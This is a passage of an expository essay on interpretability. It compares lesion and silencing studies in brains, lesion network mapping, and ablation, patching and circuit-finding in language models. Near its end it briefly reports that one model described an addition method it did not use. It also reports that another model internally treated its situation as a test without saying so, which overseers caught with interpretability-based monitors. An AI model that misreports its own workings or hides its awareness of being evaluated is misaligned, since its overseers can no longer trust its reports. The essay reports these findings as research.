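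Jonas and Kording's other methods gave results that looked much like findings about brains. Some transistors switched on more often when the last pixel drawn had a particular brightness, just as some neurons in the visual system respond best to particular stimuli. But the five transistors they present as examples have no direct role in setting the brightness. The average activity in each area of the chip had rhythms resembling brain waves, but these rhythms were a by-product of the computation. When they grouped transistors by their connections, they found several types, though the chip physically has only one type of transistor.

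Other methods did better. Granger causality tests whether the past activity of one area helps predict what another will do next. It correctly detected that the registers, which hold numbers the chip is using, affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But in *Pitfall* it did not detect the accumulator's influence on the registers.

Another method summarised the activity of all the transistors as six patterns, some of which closely matched two important signals, the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. But Jonas and Kording recognised these signals by comparing the patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew, and nobody has such a list for the brain.

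How much this tells us about brains is open to dispute. Damaging a single transistor stopped every game in 44 per cent of cases, whereas most animals can lose a neuron without any obvious effect. There are exceptions in simple nervous systems, such as the fly's H1 neuron. Brains also have noisy components, do far more in parallel, and evolved rather than being designed by a small team. Jonas and Kording accept that these differences are a reason for caution, but reply that many of them should make the chip easier to understand, since it has few parts, no noise and only one kind of component, and they could run any experiment on it.

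A better objection is that a video game uses many of the chip's circuits at once, while a neuropsychologist would try to find a simpler task. Jonas and Kording agree that they would have learned more from lesions if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation, but they doubt that anyone can isolate one operation so cleanly in a brain. Comparing how people read irregular words and made-up ones is an attempt to do so, and it works better than comparing two video games because the reading tasks share so much. But each task still requires the reader to see the letters, hold them in mind and speak.

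The experiment clearly shows that we can't always infer a part's function from what fails without it. It doesn't measure how often that inference is wrong in brains, where parts may be more specialised for particular capabilities than transistors are.

### Sudden inactivation and lasting damage

Unlike a broken chip, a brain changes after an injury. Experimenters can also temporarily silence part of an animal's brain with a drug or light. This seems to be the cleaner method because the rest of the brain has no time to adapt.

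Timothy Otchy, Bence Ölveczky and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, found a serious problem with inferring a brain area's function from the effects of disabling it. Briefly silencing the motor cortex of rats badly disrupted movements they had learned for a task, and silencing an area called Nif in songbirds did the same to their courtship songs. Yet after permanent lesions to the same areas, animals recover both skills on their own. If Nif held something indispensable to the song, destroying it should have been at least as bad as switching it off.

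Nif sends signals to HVC, another area that controls song. Otchy and colleagues found that silencing Nif immediately disrupted activity in HVC. When they permanently lesioned Nif, HVC's activity returned to normal within days, and the song recovered with it. They suggest that HVC's neurons adjusted to the loss of input, as neurons often do to keep their activity within a normal range.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron in HVC fires when its total input reaches 10. Nif supplies a steady 4, and other neurons add 8 at the moment when the bird should sing a certain note. The total is 12, so the neuron fires. Without Nif, the total is only 8, and the bird misses the note. If the neuron becomes more excitable over the next few days and needs only 7, it will fire at the right moment again, even without Nif. In this example, the other neurons determine when the bird sings the note, and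 Nif only keeps the HVC neuron close enough to firing for their input to work.

Silencing an area can therefore make it seem to have a function that belongs to another area. Waiting for the animal to recover can cause the opposite mistake. If the lost area helped produce the song but other areas learned to take over, a bird tested a month later would seem never to have needed the lost area.

The same recovery can thus mean either that another area has learned the job or that an area that always did it has started working again. One way to tell is to prevent the animal from practising, because relearning should need practice, whereas neurons that are only readjusting their excitability might not. Recording from connected areas, as Otchy and colleagues did, also helps. Researchers can seldom do either with stroke patients, whom they often first test months after the stroke.

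### Lesion-symptom mapping

Lesion-symptom mapping uses data from many patients to search the whole brain for areas where damage is associated with a particular problem. Researchers trace each patient's lesion on a scan, fit the scans to a standard brain, and divide that brain into small cubes called voxels. For each voxel, they compare the test scores of patients with and without damage there. They skip voxels that are damaged in too few patients, and set a strict threshold for statistical significance in the rest, because thousands of comparisons would otherwise produce many differences by chance.

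*Critical‐Network Lesion‐Symptom Mapping* (Walker, Kurteff and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems that a strict threshold doesn't solve. People with larger lesions tend to do worse on most tests, so a voxel that only large lesions reach may look important when it isn't. And strokes follow blood vessels, so neighbouring areas often die together.

Suppose the same artery feeds two brain areas, A and B, and only damage to A affects reading, lowering a patient's score from 90 to 50. Of 20 stroke patients, eight have lost both areas, two only A, two only B, and eight neither. Patients who lost B average 58 and the rest average 82. They differ by 24 points entirely because most people who lost B also lost A.

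Walker and colleagues try to separate the two effects by predicting each patient's score from two quantities:

*y* = β₁ × (damage inside the region) + β₂ × (damage outside it) + error

If a region matters especially for the task, damage inside it should reduce performance more per voxel than damage elsewhere. Researchers first select regions that pass this kind of test, then try every combination of them (32,767 for 15 regions). They keep the combinations that predict scores better than total lesion size does in patients left out of the calculation. If several combinations predict about equally well, they report all of them.

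This improves on testing each voxel separately, but it relies on patients who lost only one of the two areas, like the four in the example. If every stroke had destroyed both areas or neither, no statistical method could show which one mattered.

### Lesion network mapping

Sometimes patients with the same symptom have lesions in quite different places. Lesion network mapping, which Aaron Boes, Michael Fox and others introduced in 2015, starts from the idea that these lesions might disrupt a single network. It usually has three steps:

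1. Mark the location of each patient's lesion on a standard brain.
2. Using scans of healthy people at rest, measure how closely activity at that location rises and falls with activity in every other voxel. Combine the results into one connectivity map for the lesion.
3. Average the maps of all the patients, or count how many lesions are connected to each voxel.

*Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression* combines 61 lesions with brain scans of 1,000 healthy young adults. It uses healthy brains because nobody had scanned the patients before their injuries. All the information about connections therefore comes from the healthy adults, and each patient contributes only the location of a lesion.

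The neuroscientist Martijn van den Heuvel noticed that published maps for very different conditions looked alike. van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, trace this to the arithmetic. Since the healthy scans are the same every time, one can work out all the connections in advance and store them in a table, *C*, with a row and a column for every region. The map for a lesion in region *i* is then just row *i* of the table. If *n*ᵢ patients have a lesion in region *i*, and each lesion covers one region, the combined value for region *r* is

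*L*ᵣ = Σᵢ *n*ᵢ*C*ᵢᵣ

The method adds up rows of one fixed table, counting each region's row once for every lesion in that region. On 100 real and 100 artificial lesions, maps from this shortcut had an average correlation of 0.96 with maps from the full procedure. The shortcut takes under ten seconds for a typical set of 50 lesions, while the full procedure takes at least ten hours.

A simple example is a brain with only three regions, in which H is a hub with strong connections to both A and B. The numbers are invented, and the table leaves out each region's correlation with itself.

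| | A | B | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| **B** | 0.1 | – | 0.5 |
| **H** | 0.6 | 0.5 | – |

Ten patients with one disorder have four lesions in A, three in B and three in H. Ten patients with another have three in A, four in B and three in H. For the first disorder, the average for H is (4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.5) ÷ 10 = 0.39. The other values follow in the same way:

| Lesions in A, B, H | A | B | H |
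|---|---|---|---|
| First disorder: 4, 3, 3 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Second disorder: 3, 4, 3 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Equal numbers in each | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.37 |

Both disorders seem to involve a network centred on H, but lesions spread evenly over the brain seem to as well. The last row of the table is the sum of each region's connections divided by three. Any widely scattered set of lesions will give values close to those in that row, whatever the patients' symptoms.

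Van den Heuvel and colleagues found this pattern in real data. They took a set of lesions that disrupt people's sense of controlling their own actions and moved them to other places on the cortex 1,000 times. The resulting maps had a median correlation of 0.75 with the original map. With entirely random locations, the median was 0.84. Of 102 published maps for many different conditions, 78 significantly resembled the sums of the rows.

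These results are damaging, but the formula alone doesn't make every map the same. If all ten lesions were in H, the example's values would be 0.6 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for H. The maps converge when the lesions are scattered or the rows of the table are already similar. Across the 102 published maps, the average correlation between pairs was 0.40, ignoring sign. Two maps with that correlation share only 16 per cent of their variance, so many of the published maps are far from identical.

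Van den Heuvel and colleagues also report that nine basic properties of the table explain, on average, 93 per cent of the variation within a map. They conclude that the maps contain almost nothing specific to a disorder. This doesn't follow, because the mixture of those properties could still differ reliably from one disorder to another, just as different mixtures of red, green and blue produce different colours on a screen. Their better evidence is that, of the 78 maps for which they had the lesions, 70 couldn't be told apart from maps of random lesions, even by a lenient test.

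### Specificity tests and corrected methods

Fox and the psychiatrist Shan Siddiqi reply that careful studies already allow for the overlap. They say that van den Heuvel's team left out specificity tests, which compare the maps for one symptom with maps for others (Askham, 2026, *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*). *A human memory circuit derived from brain lesions causing amnesia*, for instance, compared 53 lesions that caused amnesia with 490 that weren't specific to memory problems, and with another 63 that caused symptoms such as pain and hallucinations. These comparisons should cancel out anything common to all lesions. Siddiqi and Fox re-analysed their own data with the help of statisticians and concluded that the method does find networks specific to a condition.

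Van den Heuvel doesn't think further tests can help, because every map still comes from the same table. He argues in his paper that a large mixture of other lesions produces roughly the sums of the rows, so the specificity test only checks whether a map differs from those sums. His team simulated sets of lesions with no symptom attached and varied how much they overlapped. With slight overlap, 64 per cent of the sets passed both the usual tests, and with somewhat more overlap, 97 per cent did.

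The simulations show that a map can pass a specificity test because its lesions cluster in one place, even if the network has nothing to do with the symptom. The test correctly detects that clustered lesions differ from lesions scattered everywhere. But the connections are the same for every disorder, so any difference between two maps has to come from where the lesions are.

*Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter procedure, similar to one by Andrew Zalesky and Robin Cash. The procedure moves the lesions to random places 10,000 times, keeping their sizes and shapes and roughly how much they overlap. A voxel counts only if it is connected to more of the real lesions than of the random ones. Hubs are connected to almost everything, including the random lesions, so they must be connected to more of the real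 lesions than other regions must be to count.

Three sets of lesions produced a network under this test. The network for visual problems was mainly the visual cortex and the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eyes. The network for amnesia included the hippocampus, and the one for stuttering was mostly the putamen, a structure deep in the brain. No network emerged from the migraine data, from a random mixture of real lesions, or from a set of artificial lesions. The migraine result is hard to interpret because the data were only 11 locations with reduced grey matter, which may be too few to detect a real network. The visual result is reassuring, but lesions that cause visual problems are often in the visual system, so a map of the lesions themselves might have looked similar.

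Cui and colleagues also directly compare two related symptoms: being unaware of one's paralysis and being unaware of one's blindness. When they removed what the two maps had in common, mainly motor areas remained for the first symptom and visual areas for the second. The shared part included a region linked to awareness of one's own body. Comparing related symptoms is more informative than a comparison with hundreds of unrelated lesions, for the same reason that irregular words are better compared with made-up words than with sums.

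Van den Heuvel and colleagues are wary of corrections based on random lesions because such lesions all give similar maps. This objection seems weak, since the more alike the random maps are, the easier it should be to notice a real one that differs. The failure of 70 of the 78 maps is a stronger reason to doubt the published networks, though a few may be genuine.

Even with a corrected map, researchers still have to show that the connections add information beyond the locations of the lesions. They could test whether the map predicts new patients' symptoms better than lesion location alone. In The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*, Boes said that his laboratory often finds such an improvement. But Askham describes a 2020 study in which lesion network mapping failed to predict impairments after a stroke.

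## Ablation and circuit-finding in artificial neural networks

An artificial neural network exists as numbers in a computer, so a researcher can read the state of every part, remove any part, rerun the network on exactly the same input, and then put the part back. A neurologist studying a stroke can't choose where it strikes, reverse it, or look up what the dead cells were doing the day before. The network also doesn't heal or learn between tests, and its parts can be removed individually, whereas a stroke often damages neighbouring areas together because they share an artery.

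The simulated microprocessor that Jonas and Kording damaged had the same advantages, but engineers had designed it and knew how it worked. Nobody designed the procedures inside a trained network. Its makers choose a structure and a goal, and an automatic process then adjusts the strengths of what may be billions of connections. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find out what procedures a network has learned.

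### The parts of a language model

A language model is a network trained to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common method splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and updates the vectors in a series of layers.

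Most layers contain attention heads and MLPs. Attention heads move information from one token's position to another. If "baseball" appears earlier in a sentence, for example, they can change the vector for "bat" so that it no longer suggests an animal. MLPs process the vector at each position separately. Each component adds its output to the vector, and after the last layer the model converts the result into a probability for every possible next token.

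### What to put in place of a missing part

Later layers need a number from every earlier component, so ablating a component means replacing its output with another number. Suppose a component outputs 10, 11 or 15, equally often, and the network adds this output to several other numbers to produce its answer. We measure the component's importance by how far the answer moves, on average, when we ablate it.

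| Ablation | What replaces the part's output | Average change in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 12 |
| Mean | Its average output, 12 | 2 |
| Resample | Its output on another input, chosen at random | 2.2 |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage, here 11 | 1.7 |

All four methods remove the same information, because none of the replacements depends on the current input. But the part looks about seven times as important under zero ablation as under optimal ablation.

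*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two kinds of damage that ablating part of a network can do. Deletion is the loss of the information the part carried. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value, which may make the network treat the input as a different one or put later layers into a state that never occurred in training. The paper introduces optimal ablation, which keeps spoofing as low as possible by replacing the part's output with the constant that does the least damage. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so on average it can't do less damage than the best constant.

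They compared the methods on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, optimal ablation caused 11 per cent as much damage as zero ablation, 33 per cent as much as mean ablation and 18 per cent as much as resample ablation. Most of the damage measured by the older methods therefore came from spoofing.

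The choice of ablation method also affects which components seem to matter most. Li and Janson ranked the components by a fifth method, counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on a matching prompt that has different names. This ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the ranking from optimal ablation, but only 0.59 with the ranking from zero ablation. Counterfactual ablation is an imperfect standard because the matching prompt shares most of its words with the original and can leave useful information in place.

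The best ablation method depends on the question. In the songbird example, silencing Nif was a zero ablation, and it stopped the HVC neuron from firing. A mean ablation would have kept Nif's steady input and left the song intact, but hidden the neuron's dependence on that input.

### Activation patching

In activation patching, an investigator runs the network on two inputs and copies the state of one part from one run into the same part during the other. Like ablation, patching can show that a part matters, but it can also show what the part's state represents, because the investigator can predict how the copied state should change the answer.

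Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a version of this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might work out that the state is Texas and then find the capital, or it might have learned to associate Dallas directly with Austin. The team found features that represented Texas and replaced them with the features for California from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

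If the model had relied only on an association between Dallas and Austin, this swap should have made no difference. But the team also found a shortcut of this kind operating alongside the two-step route. Some other swaps, in which the replacement was not a US state, worked only when the team made the new features unusually strong.

Patching can also restore information that an ablation removed. In a method that Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, the investigator adds random noise to the words "Eiffel Tower" in a prompt about the tower's location, which makes the model less likely to answer "Paris". The investigator then restores the original state of one group of components at a time and measures how much of the lost probability returns.

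The noise is itself a kind of ablation, and Li and Janson found that the results depended on which kind they used. When they replaced the noise with an optimal constant in a larger version of GPT-2, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 43 per cent of the lost probability. With noise, no group of five attention layers at that token recovered more than about 20 per cent. For groups in the middle of the network, the average recovery was 2 per cent with the constant and 7 per cent with noise. Someone using noise would have concluded that the computation was spread much more widely across layers.

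### Circuits and self-repair

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that is supposed to account for one behaviour. The best-known example is the one Kevin Wang and colleagues traced in 2022 for the prompts about Mary and John. A good circuit should be faithful, meaning it behaves like the whole network when everything outside it is ablated; complete, meaning it includes everything the network uses for the task; and minimal, meaning it includes nothing else.

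Faithfulness also depends on the kind of ablation. When Li and Janson used the older methods, a search program found circuits smaller than Wang's that did 84 to 85 per cent less damage. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size did only 29 per cent less. Wang's circuit, which people had built by careful study, therefore looked poor under the older methods but fairly close to the best possible under optimal ablation.

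It is difficult to identify every part of a circuit because of self-repair, in which later parts of the network compensate for one that an investigator has removed. Wang and colleagues found that when they ablated the attention heads that copy the right name into the answer, other heads that had contributed little before did much of the copying.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that head A adds 6 to the score for "John" and head B adds only 1, because A's output holds B back. If we ablate A, B adds 5. The score falls from 7 to 5, which suggests that A contributes only 2, a third of what it adds. The songbirds took days to recover, but the network makes up the loss within a single run, without any change to its connections. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues called this the Hydra effect and found it even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network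 during training and might be expected to produce backups.

This example also shows how to test for completeness. A circuit containing A but not B scores 6, close to the network's 7, so it seems fairly faithful. If we remove A from both, the circuit scores 0 and the network scores 5. This difference shows that the circuit lacks something the network can use.

### How a Claude model adds 36 and 59

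Most neurons in a language model seem to respond to several unrelated things, which makes circuits of neurons hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a set of 30 million features to stand in for Claude 3.5 Haiku's MLPs. Few of these features are active at any one time, and many correspond to a recognisable concept. For a given prompt, the team draws a graph of the features that influenced the answer, removes the unimportant ones, and tests the rest by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

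When the model adds 36 and 59, the graph contains two parallel pathways. An approximate pathway leads from features for adding something near 57 to a feature for adding about 36 to about 60, and then to a feature for a sum near 92. The other pathway deals only with the last digits. It leads from a feature for adding a number that ends in 9 to one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and then to a feature for sums that end in 5.

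Together these give the right answer, because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. This works only if the rough estimate is within 5 of the true sum, so an estimate of 89 would have given 85.

A child using the method taught in school adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes down the 5, and carries the 1, which she adds to 3 and 5 to get 9. The pathways the team found in the model don't include a carry, so the child and the model are not strongly equivalent, although they both answer 95.

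When the researchers asked the model how it had got its answer, it described the school method, including the carried 1. But the graph for that conversation showed that the same features as before had produced 95. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating people's written explanations, but learned to add separately, as training strengthened whatever improved its predictions. A model's plausible account of its method is therefore weak evidence that it used that method.

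The feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in unexpected contexts, such as when the model predicted the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the team replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit of a sum. This is stronger evidence than the graph alone because the team ran the experiment on the original model.

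The explanation is incomplete because the graph takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can't show how the model selects the tokens it draws on. In the citation example, nobody knows how the model detects that addition is needed. Lindsey and colleagues also chose their examples from cases that worked. They say the graphs gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

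### Many explanations that pass the same tests

Even if an explanation passes every test, another one might pass them too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for competing explanations in networks small enough that they could list the candidates. Their main example was a network with two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output. They trained it to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one input is 1.

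Many researchers look for a circuit and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit in a network on its own, and 85 of them got every answer right. For each of those 85, they then looked for ways to fit the neurons' activity by reading the neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR. They found an average of about 536 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

Other researchers begin with an algorithm and look for it in the network. One way to compute XOR is to work out *a* OR *b* and *a* AND *b*, then output 1 if OR is true and AND is false. Another is to work out "*a* but not *b*" and "*b* but not *a*", then output 1 if either is true.

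We can use a form of activation patching to test whether certain neurons hold the value of AND. If we take the value of AND for the inputs (1, 1), which is 1, and copy it into the algorithm's calculation for (1, 0), OR and AND are both 1, so the answer changes from 1 to 0. We then copy the state of the chosen neurons from the network's run on (1, 1) into its run on (1, 0) and check whether its answer also changes to 0. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the algorithm and the network agree.

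Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways to match the algorithms' steps to a network's neurons with perfect accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm. They then repeated the experiment on networks trained on various logic gates, with two to five neurons in each middle layer. As the networks grew, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. No network had exactly one interpretation of one circuit.

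Some of these explanations may be compatible. Running a circuit alone shows only that it is sufficient for the task, and a network can contain more than one sufficient circuit. XOR also has just four possible pairs of inputs, so there are few cases that could expose a wrong explanation. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute up to four logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, so networks that perform more tasks may be less ambiguous.

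These replies don't deal with the two algorithms, because both passed when the swaps were made in the whole network. The problem also doesn't seem confined to XOR. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, but Adam Davies and Ashkan Khakzar warn in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) that different ways of analysing the same behaviour can produce different circuits in these models too. Researchers have to choose the smallest parts they will consider, and they usually assume that each part performs only one operation.

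Having several explanations that work may not be a problem for someone who only wants to predict or control a network, but finding out which algorithm it uses requires a stricter test. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one in these experiments, and it would be odd to reject a quite different explanation because it used one more neuron.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

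In larger networks, the information for one step of an algorithm may be spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore apply a mathematical map to the network's state before they look for the algorithm's variables. They usually use only linear maps, which can only combine neurons' activity in fixed proportions.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without this restriction, and under fairly weak assumptions, some map gives a perfect match for any network and any algorithm. The most important assumption is that different inputs leave the network in different states. A complicated enough map can then perform the computation that the investigator attributes to the network. It identifies the input from the network's state, calculates the algorithm's variables, and converts any change to those variables back into a state that produces the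 right answer.

The same thing happened in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested untrained language models, whose connections were random, on the task about Mary and John. Using flexible maps, they reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent.

This makes Searle's worry about computation more precise. The effect of changing a network's state doesn't depend on an observer, but whether the change counts as "setting AND to 1" depends on the map, and an observer who can choose any map can find any algorithm. Linear maps avoid this problem, but only by assuming that networks encode information linearly, and there is good evidence that they don't always. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be. But they found that simpler maps were enough as a language model's training progressed, so a map's simplicity may be evidence that the network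 has learned something like the algorithm.

### How hard circuits are to find

A network with 1,000 parts has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible circuits. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham showed in 2025 that many versions of the search for a circuit, including the search for the smallest faithful one, are intractable, so the time any reliable method needs is expected to grow explosively with the size of the network. For many of these versions, accepting an approximate answer doesn't help. These results describe the worst case, and the networks that people actually train may be easier to search.

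One way to make the search easier is to require less of the circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of minimal circuit, using a toy network with inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂. Its six parts output *x*₂, *x*₁, *x*₁, *x*₁ XOR *x*₂, *x*₁ XOR *x*₂, and 0. The network combines all six by XOR, which cancels equal pairs, so its output is always *x*₂.

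| Kind of circuit | Requirement, besides being faithful | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is at least one part whose removal breaks it | Parts 1 to 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | Parts 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any part or group of parts breaks it | Parts 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit is faithful | Part 1 |

Adolfi and colleagues found a fast method for finding quasi-minimal circuits. Suppose an investigator removes a network's 1,000 parts one by one in a fixed order. The network is faithful at the start and not at the end, so removing one of the parts must break it. The investigator can find such a part in about ten tests by checking the halfway point, then the middle of whichever half contains a break, and so on. Finding a locally minimal circuit could take up to about a million tests. However, the fast method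 is much less informative, because hundreds of the parts left in the circuit may be unnecessary.

Hadad and colleagues also provide a way to prove that a circuit is faithful to the network. Researchers normally test a circuit on a sample of inputs, but a tiny change to one of those inputs can make the circuit and the network disagree. The new method joins the network to a copy of the circuit, gives both the same input, and uses verification software to prove that their outputs stay close for every input within a certain distance of the samples. Another version proves that the circuit stays faithful for a range of replacement values in the ablated parts, so the result doesn't depend on choosing one kind of ablation. So far they have applied this to standard image-recognition networks, which are far smaller than current language models.

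More than one explanation can satisfy a guarantee of this kind. In the toy network, part 1 alone gives the right answer for every input, and so do parts 2 and 4 together, although these two circuits share no parts.

### How far full reverse-engineering has got

Behaviour can provide evidence that studying circuits doesn't. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply Marr's three levels to language models. At the computational level, they start from the models' training task, predicting the next token. This suggests that a model should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where how common it is should make no difference. When GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list, it was right 97 per cent of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17 per cent if it was 29, presumably because people write "30"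 more often. At the algorithmic level, Ku and colleagues use errors and judgements of similarity, as psychologists do with people. At the implementation level, they compare activation patching to experiments that control neurons with light. They accept that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation, as Pillow argued about brains. The training task is only a starting point, since it doesn't specify how a model adds or which facts it will learn.

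Keller and Eisenmann point out that we already know a neural network's hardware consists of logic gates, its software is a well-defined series of calculations, and people chose its training goal. Yet nobody can predict all of a model's capabilities from these facts, and Keller and Eisenmann think current methods are still far from explaining those capabilities. Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what we understand about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow.

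Two leading teams have moved away from trying to close this gap completely. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems in AI safety. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change a year later at Anthropic, whose team had produced the study of addition. That team used to aim mainly at fully understanding networks' mechanisms, but now favours work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is urgency, because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Another is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved hard to obtain.

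Translating a model's internal states into ordinary language has gone better. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe a state in words and another to reconstruct the state from the description. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model represented its situation as a test without saying so. Such descriptions may show what information a state contains, but not how the model computed it. The training also rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true descriptions. Lindsey says that Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, though they aren't yet reliable enough to be its main defence.

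In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons are understandable after all, even in the largest models, and that the field misread its early evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of a well-known image network had seemed interpretable, but he reports that at least 99 per cent were after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data. If he is right, researchers could study networks directly instead of through substitutes like the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they would still have to work out how the neurons combine.

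## Information and the form in which it is represented

A neuron that fires whenever a reader sees the word "yacht" carries information about that word, but the rest of her brain may not use it. The brain might encode the information in the firing rate of one cell, the timing of its spikes or a pattern across thousands of cells. An experiment that shows whether the information is present, whether the brain uses it or how it is encoded often leaves the other two questions open.

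### Carrying information and using it

The mathematician Claude Shannon worked out how to measure information in 1948. One bit is the amount needed to settle which of two equally likely events has happened. Suppose a light is equally likely to be red or green, and a cell usually fires for red and stays silent for green. Whichever colour appears, the cell responds correctly 90 per cent of the time. Someone who can observe only the cell is still slightly unsure of the colour, and Shannon's formula gives the remaining uncertainty as

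−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

The initial uncertainty was 1 bit, so the cell carries about 0.53 bits of information about the light. A cell that responded wrongly 90 per cent of the time would carry just as much, because an observer could reverse its signal.

This calculation doesn't include the rest of the brain. If a surgeon cut all the cell's outgoing connections, the cell would still carry 0.53 bits about the colour. An experimenter could guess the colour by recording the cell's activity with an electrode, but the animal couldn't use that activity.

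De-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016) argue in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* that neuroscientists tend to study how an experimenter could interpret brain activity rather than how other parts of the brain could. They give the example of a wire between a thermostat's temperature gauge and its heater. The heater might stay on for as long as current flows, switch between on and off whenever a pulse arrives, or respond only to the timing of the pulses. Measuring the wire alone could not show which of these the heater does.

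They conclude that a signal without a receiver isn't information. This is partly a choice of words, and it seems clearer to say the signal carries information the system doesn't use.

Information can also be present in a format that is hard to use. The cells that connect the eye to the brain carry everything the reader can learn from the page by sight, and later processing can lose some of this information but can't add to it. But the word "yacht" activates a different set of these cells when it moves slightly or appears in capitals, so no simple combination of them picks out the word. Later stages of vision put the information into a format that the rest of the brain can use more easily.

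### From decoding to representation

Decoding experiments test what information a pattern of brain activity carries. In a typical experiment, people look at stripes that tilt left or right while a scanner records a signal related to neural activity in each voxel. A program called a classifier is trained on some of the scans to tell the two tilts apart. If it does better than chance on the other scans, the pattern of activity carries information about tilt.

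Many researchers then infer that the area represents tilt. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this inference the "decoder's dictum" and argue that it fails. A representation has to play a role in the system because of the information it carries. The inference therefore also requires that some other part of the brain responds to the same information as the classifier, and that this response affects what the person then thinks or does.

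Researchers usually defend this premise by using only linear classifiers. A linear classifier multiplies the activity of each voxel by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total passes a threshold. A single neuron can do something similar with its inputs, so the next brain area could plausibly read whatever the classifier can. Researchers distrust more complicated classifiers because, like the flexible maps that Sutter and colleagues used on untrained networks, they may compute the answer themselves instead of reading it from the activity.

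However, a neuron receives signals from other neurons, not from voxels, and a voxel three millimetres across contains something like 40,000 neurons. In V1, the first area of the cortex to process vision, neurons that prefer the same tilt lie together in columns. The columns are too small for an ordinary scan to separate, yet classifiers can tell from the scan which tilt a person is seeing. This may be because some voxels contain more columns for one tilt than another, or because the preferred tilt varies across V1's map of the visual field. The classifier may also be detecting activity caused by the edges of the striped patch the person is viewing. We know from other evidence that V1 represents tilt, but the classifier may be relying on a by-product rather than on the signals that neurons receive.

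Decoding can also point to the wrong area. In one study that Ritchie and colleagues describe, a classifier identified motion with 86 per cent accuracy from V1 but only 65 per cent from V5/MT+, an area that specialises in motion. Failing to decode information from an area also doesn't show that the information is missing. In monkeys, recordings from single neurons show that certain areas strongly represent whose face the animal is looking at, but classifiers couldn't decode this from scans of the same areas.

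### Testing whether the brain uses the information

One way to test whether the brain uses a pattern of activity is to compare correct responses with errors. If the brain doesn't use the pattern, the pattern should be just as clear on wrong answers as on correct ones. Williams, Dang and Kanwisher (2007), in *Only some spatial patterns of fMRI response are read out*, scanned people as they judged the category of a shape. Activity carried information about the category both in early visual areas and in the lateral occipital cortex, a later area, but the pattern was stronger on correct trials only in the later area.

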